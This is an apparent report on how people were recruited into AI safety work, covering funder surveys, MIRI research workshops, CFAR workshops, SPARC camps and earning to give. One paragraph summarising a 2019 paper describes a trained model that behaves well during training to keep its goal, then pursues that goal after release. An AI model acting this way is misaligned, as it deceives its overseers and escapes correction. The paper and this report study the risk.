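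Bergal suspects that such delays are common. She speculates that people often engage with these ideas online in a detached way, and that meeting others at a similar stage makes changing careers seem like a real possibility. The 2020 answers about first contact loosely fit this idea. Respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of about 20, and they were somewhat more likely than EA Survey respondents to have come through LessWrong or the Harry Potter novel. But the most common introduction was through a friend, partner or relative. Rose credited the book rather than the friend when a friend had only recommended it, so the figures understate how often another person was involved.

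The other seven people in Bergal's post don't mention the forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, started with a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that someone gave him in his first week at university. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research credits a student group at Harvard. Bergal chose people who had entered the field within the past five years and warns that the selection is partly cherry-picked, so we can't estimate how common forum reading is from the two out of nine who mention it.

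### How far to trust the answers

The choice of respondents could change the ranking. In 2020 some of the advisers worked for organisations on the list. In 2023 some respondents came through organisations that run programmes for newcomers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that university groups had supplied 50 of the 329 names, and that all 50 people credited their group and none credited Yudkowsky. Among the other 279 respondents, 11% would have named a university group and 13% Yudkowsky's writing, which reverses their order. Bergal does not report how many names came from university groups.

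The answers also depend a lot on who is asked. In 2020, Rethink Priorities put a similar question to a much wider group in its open EA Survey, and GiveWell, which recommends charities, was among the four most common answers.

Respondents also knew that a funder was asking the questions, and in 2020 the funder could see who gave each answer. Some may have hoped for future grants or owed their jobs to past ones. Bergal accepts that people may have been primed to think of programmes her team supported, and says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

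Rose gives several reasons for taking the 2020 results seriously anyway. The kind of people the survey sought are rare, and Rose thinks it reached a substantial fraction of them. Their careers also seemed valuable enough that it was worth knowing if even five of them credited the same programme. The results also changed the funder's view of how much programmes differ in influence. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few were over 100 times as influential as the rest, but found a much flatter spread. Even so, Rose treats the answers as one input into grant decisions.

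Bergal also uses the surveys to judge whether people choose careers more or less at random, in which case spending money to influence them would be hopeless. The surveys and her team's many conversations with people in the field persuade her that ordinary programmes regularly change what people do.

Some of the people she quotes say the difference was a matter of months. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants in AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says friends at Oxford got her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner, which led to a summer fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell says a grant and a fellowship were very important to his career, but thinks he would probably have entered AI governance without them.

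## MIRI's research workshops and summer fellows

MIRI published the names and employers of the people who attended its research workshops, so a whole group of recruits can be followed without relying on their memories. From 2012 to early 2020 it invited mathematicians and programmers to spend a few days or weeks on its problems, asked many of them back, and hired some. Yudkowsky and 34 other people attended the 2013 workshops, and MIRI later hired, or announced that it would hire, at least seven of those 34. In 2024 it prioritized policy and public communication and parted with its team of theorists.

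### A week on open problems

From 2006 until early 2013, MIRI put most of its effort into outreach, including Yudkowsky's Sequences. It then decided it had done enough to build a movement and turned to research. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) discusses the tactics of holding research workshops and leaving community growth to CFAR as far as possible.

MIRI modeled its later workshops on a one-week experiment in Berkeley in November 2012. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two Google engineers, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, worked on a gap Yudkowsky had admitted in his argument about self-modifying AI. If an agent acts only on what it can prove, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to its proving that a rewritten version of itself will reason reliably. Their work that week became the core of a paper on truth in probabilistic logic, and MIRI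 held five more workshops the following year.

The April 2013 workshop lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, though only five could stay throughout. The other four workshops lasted a week each. They opened with a day or two of tutorials on unsolved problems, which the participants then worked on together. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the July workshop made less progress per day than the April one, while the November and December workshops led to seven technical reports.

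MIRI began taking applications on its website in June 2013 and had received 227 serious ones by the end of the year. It judged 60 applicants promising and had yet to decide on another 47. Of the 60, 23 attended a workshop that year, and about half of those had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. The participants were mostly graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and independent researchers, almost all under 30. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above.

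Promising participants returned for later workshops. MIRI's *Research Workshops*, which lists events with their participants and the participants' affiliations at the time, describes everyone at the May 2014 workshop as a veteran of earlier ones. In the summer of 2015 MIRI ran six introductory workshops for newcomers, and in August 2016 it began a series for people with a background in machine learning. The list ends in July 2018 with a weekend for research interns.

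### Summer fellows and computer scientists

MIRI and CFAR ran two other programmes, which brought in people who were not yet ready for a research workshop or whose skills were in programming.

| Programme | Years | Places and applications | Hires MIRI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research workshops | 2012–2018 | 35 people in 2013, including Yudkowsky | Two expected from the 2013 workshops |
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | 2015–2019 | 14 people in 2016; 50 applications for 20 places in 2017; over 170 for 30 places in 2018 | One full-time and two part-time researchers from 2015 |
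| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | 2018–2020 | Eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019; attendance not published | One full-time employee and four interns from 2018 |

The summer programme was a crash course in MIRI's research. MIRI's *2016 Summer Program Recap* describes a 16-day version that began with a four-day CFAR retreat. After a rest day, the fellows took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and then worked together on research topics for three days. The fellows ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors. In 2018 the programme was called the AI Summer Fellows Program and ended with participants writing up their ideas as blog posts.

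The workshops for computer scientists lasted four or five days and were held in a former bed-and-breakfast on the California coast. They mixed CFAR-style reasoning exercises with discussion of AI forecasts and technical problems. MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. It recruited heavily among functional programmers, whose style of programming is closely linked to mathematical logic, because it thought their way of thinking suited the problems. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, just before the pandemic.

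MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) counted one full-time hire from that year's eight workshops, around ten participants with good prospects of joining within a year, and several who had gone to other safety organisations. At 15 participants each, the workshops would have had about 120 places. MIRI's 2019 fundraising appeal described these workshops as the usual source of its hires and job trials. At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to add about ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth, due in February, would bring the research team to 20.

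MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, about $950,000 more than it had forecast, partly because of recruitment. Nine research interns, who stayed for two and a half months on average, cost about $170,000, or $19,000 each. MIRI gave no figure for its workshops for computer scientists, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per hire.

Recruits could also get a grant instead of a job. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to pay skilled people to spend three to six months retraining for alignment research. In 2018, MIRI spent $54,000 of this on two people. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups.

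### Three papers and their authors

A paper lists its authors regardless of their later success. Three well-known papers from different stages of MIRI's history have 15 authors between them, with Scott Garrabrant on two.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Bárász, Christiano and four colleagues, is about computer programs that can read each other's code before playing a single round of the game. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program could safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but this approach fails if the code differs at all. The paper's alternative, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote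 them. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. "Both FairBots cooperate" meets that condition, so each program finds the proof it needs. As long as the proof system is sound, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. The main results are for idealised programs with unlimited computing power.

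*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues, gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, argues that a model adjusted in training until it scores well on its developers' chosen objective may itself pursue a goal, and that this goal may differ from the objective. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, yet people use contraception. The paper separates the problem of choosing the right objective from the problem of getting a model to adopt it, which Hubinger and his colleagues call inner alignment. In the most worrying case, a model with a different goal understands that it is in training. It might behave well so that training doesn't change its goal, then pursue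 that goal after release. The paper explains when this might happen but includes no experiments showing it in a real system.

Only the first paper clearly came out of a workshop. MIRI credits it to the April 2013 meeting, which all six authors attended and where participants improved on earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire. *Logical Induction* is not credited to any workshop in MIRI's list, although two of the 2015 introductory workshops were on the same subject. The third paper is more loosely connected to the summer programmes. Hubinger was a MIRI intern, and MIRI (2018) reports that its interns that summer worked on "subsystem alignment", its name for the area the paper covers.

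| Author | Background | First MIRI event listed | Latest post recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Robust Cooperation*** | | | |
| Mihály Bárász | Google | November 2012 workshop | MIRI announced his hiring, 2015† |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | November 2012 workshop | OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center, then the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Benya Fallenstein | University of Bristol | April 2013 workshop | MIRI, 2016† |
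| Marcello Herreshoff | Google | November 2012 workshop | Google, 2016† |
| Patrick LaVictoire | University of Wisconsin | April 2013 workshop | MIRI, 2017† |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder of MIRI | – | MIRI, 2024 |
| ***Logical Induction*** | | | |
| Scott Garrabrant | UCLA | May 2015 workshop | MIRI until June 2024, then independent |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | UC Berkeley | August 2016 workshop | MIRI, 2018† |
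| Andrew Critch | UC Berkeley, Jane Street, CFAR | April 2013 workshop | UC Berkeley, 2017, after MIRI† |
| Nate Soares | Google | December 2013 workshop | President of MIRI, 2024 |
| Jessica Taylor | Stanford | April 2013 workshop | Independent, 2017, after MIRI† |
| ***Learned Optimization*** | | | |
| Evan Hubinger | Software engineering; OpenAI internship | 2018 internship | MIRI, 2019† |
| Chris van Merwijk | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; outside collaborator on the paper† |
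| Vladimir Mikulik | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; outside collaborator on the paper† |
| Joar Skalse | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; outside collaborator on the paper† |
| Scott Garrabrant | As above | As above | As above |

† MIRI's published records give no later employer.

MIRI recorded where people worked when they came to an event, but not where they went afterward. For 11 of the 15 authors, its records stop before 2020 or list no employer, so the table is better evidence of who joined MIRI than of where its researchers work now.

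### Did the workshops cause the careers?

MIRI hired or announced the hiring of nine of the 14 authors other than Yudkowsky. It did the same for seven of the 34 people at the 2013 workshops, or about a fifth. The seven were Bárász, Critch, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares, Taylor and Abram Demski. The workshop rate is a fairer guide to what happened to people who attended, because those who came once and lost interest rarely became authors. Some authors were also hired before their paper came out. Four of the five who wrote *Logical Induction* were on MIRI's staff by August 2016.

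Even a fifth may overstate the workshops' effect, because many of the participants were unusually able and already interested. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on AI theory in the 2000s. Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010. Bárász had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to MIRI, and a job at Google. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced the arrival of Critch, who had helped found CFAR. Attending also didn't necessarily change someone's job. Herreshoff went to workshops from 2012 to 2016, and MIRI listed him at Google every time.

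Soares's career is the best evidence that the workshops had an effect. He studied several textbooks from MIRI's published list of recommended mathematics courses, and MIRI's review of 2013 says he could not have attended a workshop that year without them. He attended one in December while working at Google, was on the staff by May 2015, and was executive director when he wrote *I am Nate Soares AMA* that June. Without the reading list and the workshop, he would have had no obvious way to show MIRI what he could do. But someone who works through mathematics textbooks to qualify for a workshop has already gone a long way towards changing career.

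Garrabrant took a similar route. He attended a workshop in May 2015 while a doctoral student at UCLA, and then the first summer fellows programme, where MIRI counted him among the most impressive participants. MIRI offered him a job starting when he finished his doctorate. He might well have become an academic mathematician otherwise, though his research already used theoretical computer science and he had gone to MIRI twice in a few months.

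The workshops for computer scientists were partly a hiring test, which makes it even harder to separate their effect on careers from selection. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur writes that MIRI paid him for a two-day trial project, flew him from France to California for a workshop, and turned him down half a week after it ended. He found it very awkward to do exercises about his feelings in front of people who were deciding whether to hire him. Buck Shlegeris, the recruiter, replied that he had expected Arthur to know too little about AI safety to fit in at once, and that the workshop had confirmed this. Anna Salamon of CFAR added that the workshops were only partly for recruitment to MIRI, and that she hoped people would go on to various safety careers. If MIRI chose its staff by watching candidates at workshops, most of its hires would come from workshops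 even if nobody learned anything there.

Comparing attendees with applicants who did not attend would help show how much the programmes mattered. In 2013, 37 applicants whom MIRI judged promising did not come to a workshop that year. In 2018, about 140 people applied for the summer programme and did not get a place. MIRI reported these numbers but not what the applicants did next. If many of them entered alignment research anyway, the programmes mattered less than the hiring figures suggest.

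The workshops probably made the most difference for people with little or no earlier contact with MIRI, like the dozen or so who applied in 2013. The workshops at least gave them an introduction. MIRI did not name them, so there is no way to check how many changed careers.

### MIRI's verdict on its own research

MIRI's early assessment of the workshops was fairly positive, concluding that they had helped it find people to hire and make progress on open problems. The workshops had also introduced many researchers to MIRI's agenda, but fewer than it had hoped went on to work on that agenda independently. MIRI wanted more experienced participants, who would know more of the related mathematics and be better at writing for academic journals. The leading researchers it approached most often complained that its problems were too informal or too hard to follow.

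Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in five areas of agent foundations, and then graded what it had published. Three areas fell short of his predictions and two matched them. MIRI warned that the grades were not a good measure of its overall progress, because more of the research was private than he had expected. Since 2018 its policy had been to keep results private by default, so the people it recruited would have had less published work to show a later employer.

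In December 2020, Soares wrote that the newer, engineering-heavy research for which MIRI had been hiring programmers had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. A year earlier, MIRI had promised in its fundraising appeal to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021.

In January 2024 MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained that MIRI had become more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that politicians and the public had responded better than it expected to warnings about extinction. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run. A commenter thought it was too early to despair, since perhaps only 10 to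 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to alignment.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed the change and said MIRI would still support some technical research. In May, Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) set out the new objective of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI continued a small amount of alignment research and set up a technical AI governance team.

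Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI described this as "parting ways" so that they could continue as independent researchers. But Demski, who had first come to a MIRI workshop in 2013, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. He said he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

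## CFAR workshops and the SPARC summer camp

CFAR helped MIRI train its summer fellows, but most of its teaching was for people who wanted to think better about their own lives. By 2017 only about one in nine of its programmes had any focus on AI safety. CFAR still wanted its alumni to work on the world's biggest problems, and by its own count it had helped 159 of 894 do more good. It interviewed 12 alumni who were working on AI safety, and all had known about the subject before they came to CFAR.

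### What the workshops taught

According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, MIRI announced CFAR's name in May 2012, and three "minicamps" took place that summer. The standard workshop soon settled at four days. Participants learned techniques and practised them on problems of their own, usually to do with productivity. Some of the techniques come up again and again in alumni's accounts:

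- Goal factoring means listing the goals that an activity serves, then looking for better ways to meet each of them.
- A trigger-action plan ties something a person intends to do to a specific cue, such as stretching whenever the kettle goes on.
- In double crux, two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds.
- Pre-hindsight means imagining that a plan has failed and asking what went wrong.

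None of this is about AI, and its effects were often unrelated to AI too. Kuhn (2014), who attended a workshop in May 2013, reported a year later that he had almost stopped forgetting appointments, thanks to its advice on getting organised.

Fees from the standard workshops covered part of CFAR's budget, while donations paid for free programmes. In a comment on *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* (2017), CFAR's co-founder Anna Salamon asked for donations, arguing that the free programmes "can target high-impact AI stuff".

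### Participants a year later

CFAR asked everyone who attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to complete a survey about a week before it and another about a year after. Keys (2015) reports in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that 135 (69%) of the 196 people who completed the first survey also completed the second. They were 18 to 43 years old and averaged just under 27.

The table gives each change as a fraction of the standard deviation (spread) of scores before the workshop. A change of 0.3 would move a participant from the 50th percentile of those scores to the 62nd. Positive numbers are improvements.

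| Area | Statistically significant | Not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work or study 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; life satisfaction 0.17; satisfaction with romantic life 0.15 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; belief in one's ability to succeed 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; belief that people can change 0.07; openness 0.01; perfectionism −0.07 |
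| Behaviour | Emotions help more than they hinder 0.41; rate of picking up useful techniques 0.34 | Reasoning puzzle 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
| Productivity | Effective approaches to projects 0.45; motivation while working 0.24 | Efficiency 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly, when chance alone would produce about one. People did answer differently a year later, but they may have changed less than they said, and the workshop may not have been the reason.

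The two largest effects are among those Keys trusts least. The workshops taught that it is good to plan for obstacles and to get one's emotions working towards one's goals, so participants may simply have learned which answers sound best. Almost every measure was self-reported. CFAR was also surveying participants' friends, but had not finished when the study came out.

The study provided very little evidence about reasoning itself. The surveys tested for four common errors, but participants as a group showed no significant sign of three of them, which left nothing to improve. The test for the fourth was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though most people say they can't tell. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking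 at her. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did. CFAR gave the puzzle to half the participants each time, so each figure comes from only about 60 people and the difference could easily be chance.

The study had no control group. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but a larger one would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. Keys looked for signs that participants would have improved anyway, and found few. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year among people in their twenties, far less than the 0.24 rise in the study. Participants with a longer gap between their two surveys had not improved more, as they would have if they were steadily getting better for other reasons.

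It is harder to rule out that people sign up when their lives are going badly and then recover. Keys asked five CFAR staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives, and on average they guessed slightly high. This is weak evidence because it consists of only five guesses, all from people running the workshops.

People who got little from a workshop may also have ignored the later survey. If the 61 people missing from that survey had not changed at all, the effects would be 69% of their reported size, so the largest would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. Keys thinks this is probably too pessimistic, and the results barely changed when CFAR followed up with non-respondents from two workshops.

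Participants were more satisfied with their work a year later, but the study did not measure whether they had changed jobs. The more satisfied participants may include both people who stayed in the same job and people who left.

### Counting alumni who did more good

CFAR surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and June 2017 about whether it had increased their positive impact on the world. In the resulting report, CFAR (2017) counted people only if their current path seemed to have a high impact, was substantially better than their old one, and owed a significant amount to CFAR. A donor could qualify by giving effective charities $5,000 more than they would have otherwise.

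| Main type of work | Alumni counted |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| Steps towards a career in technical AI safety, with no job or track record yet | 28 |
| Other careers aligned with effective altruism | 27 |
| Effective altruist and AI organisations, such as 80,000 Hours, DeepMind and OpenAI | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working or collaborating with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR, SPARC or ESPR | 13 |
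| Other | 8 |
| **Total** | **159** |

The MIRI group and the people preparing for technical AI safety careers total 43 people, about 5% of all alumni, and most of them did not yet have a job in the field. Some people in the other groups also worked on AI, so the full share was probably a little higher.

The total of 159 is 18% of all alumni, but about 36% of those who responded, since roughly half did not. CFAR also counted about a quarter of respondents as unaffected because they had given too little detail to judge. On the other hand, CFAR staff were assessing their own programmes, and 13 people qualified through jobs at CFAR or its camps. Whether those jobs did any good depends on whether the programmes did, which the survey was meant to find out.

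CFAR then asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews. It dropped five because CFAR did not seem to have affected their path much, and two more did not reply or did not want a profile. Of the remaining 22, 12 were included for their work on AI safety, and eight of those had already made it a major focus before attending. CFAR staff had recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. Judging by these interviews, the workshops did more to get people who already cared about AI risk into useful jobs than to persuade others to care about it.

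AI-focused programmes, including the summer fellows programme, appeared to raise participants' impact about 3.3 times as much as ordinary workshops. But they admitted people who were already heading towards AI work, and CFAR warns that its predictors of impact may not be causes. CFAR also says its interviews would tend to miss anyone who had left more valuable work because of a workshop.

### What alumni thought they would have done otherwise

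In January 2017, CFAR (2017) published case studies of alumni whose work was relevant to catastrophic risks. Many of the alumni guessed what they would have done without CFAR.

| Person | Work in January 2017 | Guess at life without CFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | MIRI | Probably MIRI, but later; a 10–50% chance of never joining |
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | Probably MIRI six months later, or possibly a postdoctoral post in mathematics |
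| Patrick LaVictoire | MIRI | A 30% chance of working at MIRI instead of 60% |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind's safety team | Less involved in Boston's rationalist community, and so less likely to work on AI safety |
| Eric Rogstad | Arbital, a start-up | An ordinary software job, giving away 10% of his income |
| Stephanie Zolayvar | Arbital | Still an engineer in Seattle, earning to give |
| Peter McIntyre | 80,000 Hours | Finishing medical school, then perhaps an effective altruist organisation after a two-year delay |
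| Stefan Schubert | Centre for Effective Altruism | Much the same path a year or two later, or a more traditional academic job |
| Ben Hoffman | Independent writing on AI risk and effective altruism | Earning to give, perhaps in finance* |

\* Hoffman's guess is about life without either CFAR or the rationalist community around it.

Four of the nine alumni thought they might have ended up in similar work anyway, but later. CFAR chose the cases, and the alumni were talking to an organisation they liked, so people who got nothing from a workshop are missing from the sample.

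The accounts are better evidence of how a workshop could change a career. MIRI had talked about hiring Benya Fallenstein, but she found the idea of leaving her doctorate intolerable and couldn't say why. After a workshop in July 2013, a CFAR staff member used goal factoring to help her identify what bothered her. She decided the problems were fixable and took the job. Her move also affected Nate Soares, who says MIRI brought him on because Fallenstein asked about him, and that he would otherwise have taken at least two more years to get involved.

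Other people were influenced mainly by the people they met. Zolayvar was a Google engineer who gave mostly to global poverty charities. At CFAR events she got to know people working directly on the problems they cared about, and began to think she could do the same. She left Google in 2015 and later joined Arbital, which was building a website for discussing complicated subjects, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's. Arbital's co-founder Alexei Andreev had also been earning to give. CFAR staff had helped persuade him to do so in 2011–12, though he thinks he would have decided to anyway. The community's influence led several of these people to give up well-paid jobs they had taken in order to donate.

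Four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, were also CFAR alumni. One of them, Max Tegmark, called CFAR "instrumental" in creating the institute. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI safety researchers and leading figures in mainstream AI. The conference led to a $10 million grant from Elon Musk for safety research. Krakovna, another founder, met DeepMind's leaders there.

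### SPARC and ESPR

SPARC lasts two weeks and takes students with exceptional mathematical ability, many of whom have done very well in national or international competitions. Some classes are mathematical, and others are closer to a CFAR workshop. According to *CFAR 2017 Retrospective*, CFAR began helping to run the camp in 2012.

Open Philanthropy (2016) names five people who ran SPARC at the time. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student, was the programme manager. The others were Salamon, Andrew Critch of MIRI, the mathematician Yan Zhang, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in AI at Stanford who also raised money from companies. All except Salamon were volunteers. The camp cost about $90,000 in 2015, and the Future of Life Institute was giving it about $30,000 a year.

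A European version began in Oxford in 2016 as EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot. It moved to London the following year and took the name ESPR because its team had little overlap with the American one. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality*, ESPR takes about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19 for two weeks.

Open Philanthropy supported both camps as well as CFAR's workshops.

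| Purpose | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | $304,000 (2016), $560,000 (2018), $700,000 (2022), $180,000 (2024) | $1,744,000 |
| ESPR and its pilot | $120,000 (2016), then $340,000 | $460,000 |
| CFAR's workshops and general support | $915,000 (2016), then $1,000,000 and $375,000 (2020) | $2,290,000 |

These grants come to about $4.5 million, almost half of it for teenagers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was hard to assess SPARC's impact because the camp was so new and its students were still at school, so it relied on its high opinion of several instructors and on the students' obvious talent. Its main worry was CFAR's management, since CFAR would supervise the new logistics manager. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in whether students would learn about effective altruism and the risks of advanced AI. When it renewed the grant in 2018, it again hoped they would learn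 about effective altruism, and its *Center for Applied Rationality SPARC 2022* (2022) adds that students might go on to work on reducing global catastrophic risks.

There is little evidence about what the students did later. A few respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey credited ESPR with influencing their careers, but Neel Nanda still expected to go into finance after attending. The camps choose teenagers whom AI laboratories and trading firms would want to hire anyway, so even a long list of successful alumni would not show how much two weeks of classes had affected their careers.

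### Teaching or recruiting

In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on AI safety. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, argued that the field needed good collective reasoning more than it needed supporters, because making AI safe was a research problem and nobody yet had views that would solve it if others adopted them. CFAR would therefore teach people to think well instead of promoting its own views, an approach she called "Brier boosting" after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of predictions. It would concentrate on AI researchers who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks".

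The plan was close to Yudkowsky's original plan for LessWrong. Some of CFAR's supporters disliked hearing it stated openly. In the comments on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, one person who had enjoyed a workshop said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose work on AI they doubted. Another commenter thought AI safety was important but feared that participants would feel more pressure to accept this than to think it through.

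A lawyer who had attended an early minicamp made a more fundamental objection in a reply to Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). The lawyer argued that if CFAR's staff taught and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI, they would be tempted to discover and teach only reasoning methods that supported that worry. Work on AI risk also offers few clear signs of failure, the lawyer added, so CFAR would struggle to tell whether its methods were any good. The lawyer would probably stop donating. Others were relieved that CFAR was open about its goals, and one argued that people could plan together more easily if they knew everyone in the room was committed to AI safety.

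Salamon replied that CFAR would still give participants all the information they would want, even if CFAR thought it misleading or likely to lead them to the "wrong" conclusion. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever their views, and would avoid doing anything that would work less well if participants understood the reasons for it. She admitted that she had handled the matter badly, particularly with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to build an organisation with no favoured cause, and put this down to poor planning rather than deceit. CFAR would also keep running some general workshops, partly because it needed the income. *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) records an online debate in which Salamon suggested that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but said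 she had not found a clear way to put it.

The techniques were neutral enough that someone could use goal factoring to decide to leave AI research as easily as to join it. The workshops served as recruitment through the choice of whom to teach for free and through their funding. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, the funder valued the workshops mainly for bringing people into effective altruism or strengthening their ties to it, and CFAR particularly wanted more talented people to work on AI risk. CFAR also didn't count alumni as successes if they thought carefully about AI and went back to their old jobs.

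Still, there is little sign that CFAR turned unsuspecting people into AI researchers, since many of its alumni in AI safety were already interested in the subject when they arrived. The charge of recruiting is stronger against the summer camps, because their students were teenagers and the funder was mainly interested in what those students might come to care about.

### The programmes since 2020

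CFAR went quiet for about five years, though it held at least one standard workshop in 2022. In September 2025, *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* announced its return from "hibernation" and asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid implying that it was the only one. According to CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025), the first of the new workshops mixed classic material with new classes and went quite well. Salamon's fundraising appeal, *What's going on at CFAR?*, invited readers to say whether CFAR had helped or harmed them.

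A second pilot workshop followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) advertised another in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October. SPARC's earlier Open Philanthropy grants had gone through CFAR, but Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024) lists the camp itself as the recipient of a $180,000 grant awarded in August 2024.

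## Quantitative finance and earning to give

Some recruits took jobs at trading firms because they thought they could do more good by donating part of a trader's income than through their own labour. Yudkowsky had made the same point with his story of the lawyer at the soup kitchen. Effective altruists turned the idea into career advice, and 80,000 Hours became well known for giving it. The advice influenced Sam Bankman-Fried, who donated to AI safety while defrauding his customers, and many people who donated modest sums. By 2026, the largest expected donations were from people who owned shares in Anthropic.

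### How one donor could pay for two researchers

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, defended earning to give in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014). He compares a charity job with a lucrative but morally neutral one and gives four reasons why the second may do more good. Pay varies so much that one person's donations can cover more than one charity salary. Money can go to any cause, while a worker's skills suit only some of them. A donor who changes her mind about which cause matters most can quickly redirect her giving. A charity that loses one good applicant will usually hire another who is nearly as good, whereas whoever would otherwise have taken the lucrative job would probably have kept the money.

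Suppose a trader earns $500,000 a year and donates half of it, which pays for two research posts at $125,000 each. Suppose also that if she took a research job herself, she would displace a runner-up who would have done 80% as much as she would, and that the two researchers she funds would each do 70% as much as she would. The table shows what each choice adds, with her own output as a researcher set to 1.

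| Her choice | Other good applicants exist | No other suitable applicant exists |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the research job | 0.2 | 1 |
| Trades and donates | 1.4 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but the argument depends on the reversal between the columns. Her donations achieve seven times as much as her labour when good applicants are waiting, but when there are none, they fund posts that nobody can fill.

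The value of earning to give depends partly on what a charity can buy. A charity that distributes bed nets can spend far more on nets than on wages, so each employee can put many donors' money to use. Alignment research groups spend mostly on salaries and computing, and they run out of good uses for money sooner.

Few people give as much as the trader in the example. The median person who reported earning to give in the 2020 EA Survey donated about $2,000, so more than 60 such donors would be needed to pay for one of these positions.

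### Objections and a change of advice

Only about 1% of Americans earn $500,000 a year, and someone who can probably has abilities that would make her much better than the typical charity employee. If she takes a charity job and the runner-up would have done only a third as much, she adds 0.67 of her own output. If she instead donates enough to pay two people who each do 30% as much as she would, she adds 0.6. The case for trading is therefore weakest for the people who would be best at research, including some of those trading firms most want to hire.

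MacAskill considers two objections to earning to give in a morally controversial job. One is that the job does harm. Replaceability partly answers this, because somebody else in the job would have done much the same harm. The other is that a person may reasonably refuse, as a matter of integrity, to do something she thinks wrong, even if her refusal changes nothing.

80,000 Hours' *Why and how to earn to give* also raises the concern that a high-earning career might corrupt people, signal support for a bad system, or fail to motivate them. Corruption is a particular problem for earning to give because nearly all the good comes from donations, which the donor has to choose to make again every year. Researchers may still do useful research after losing their idealism, but a trader in that position can stop giving.

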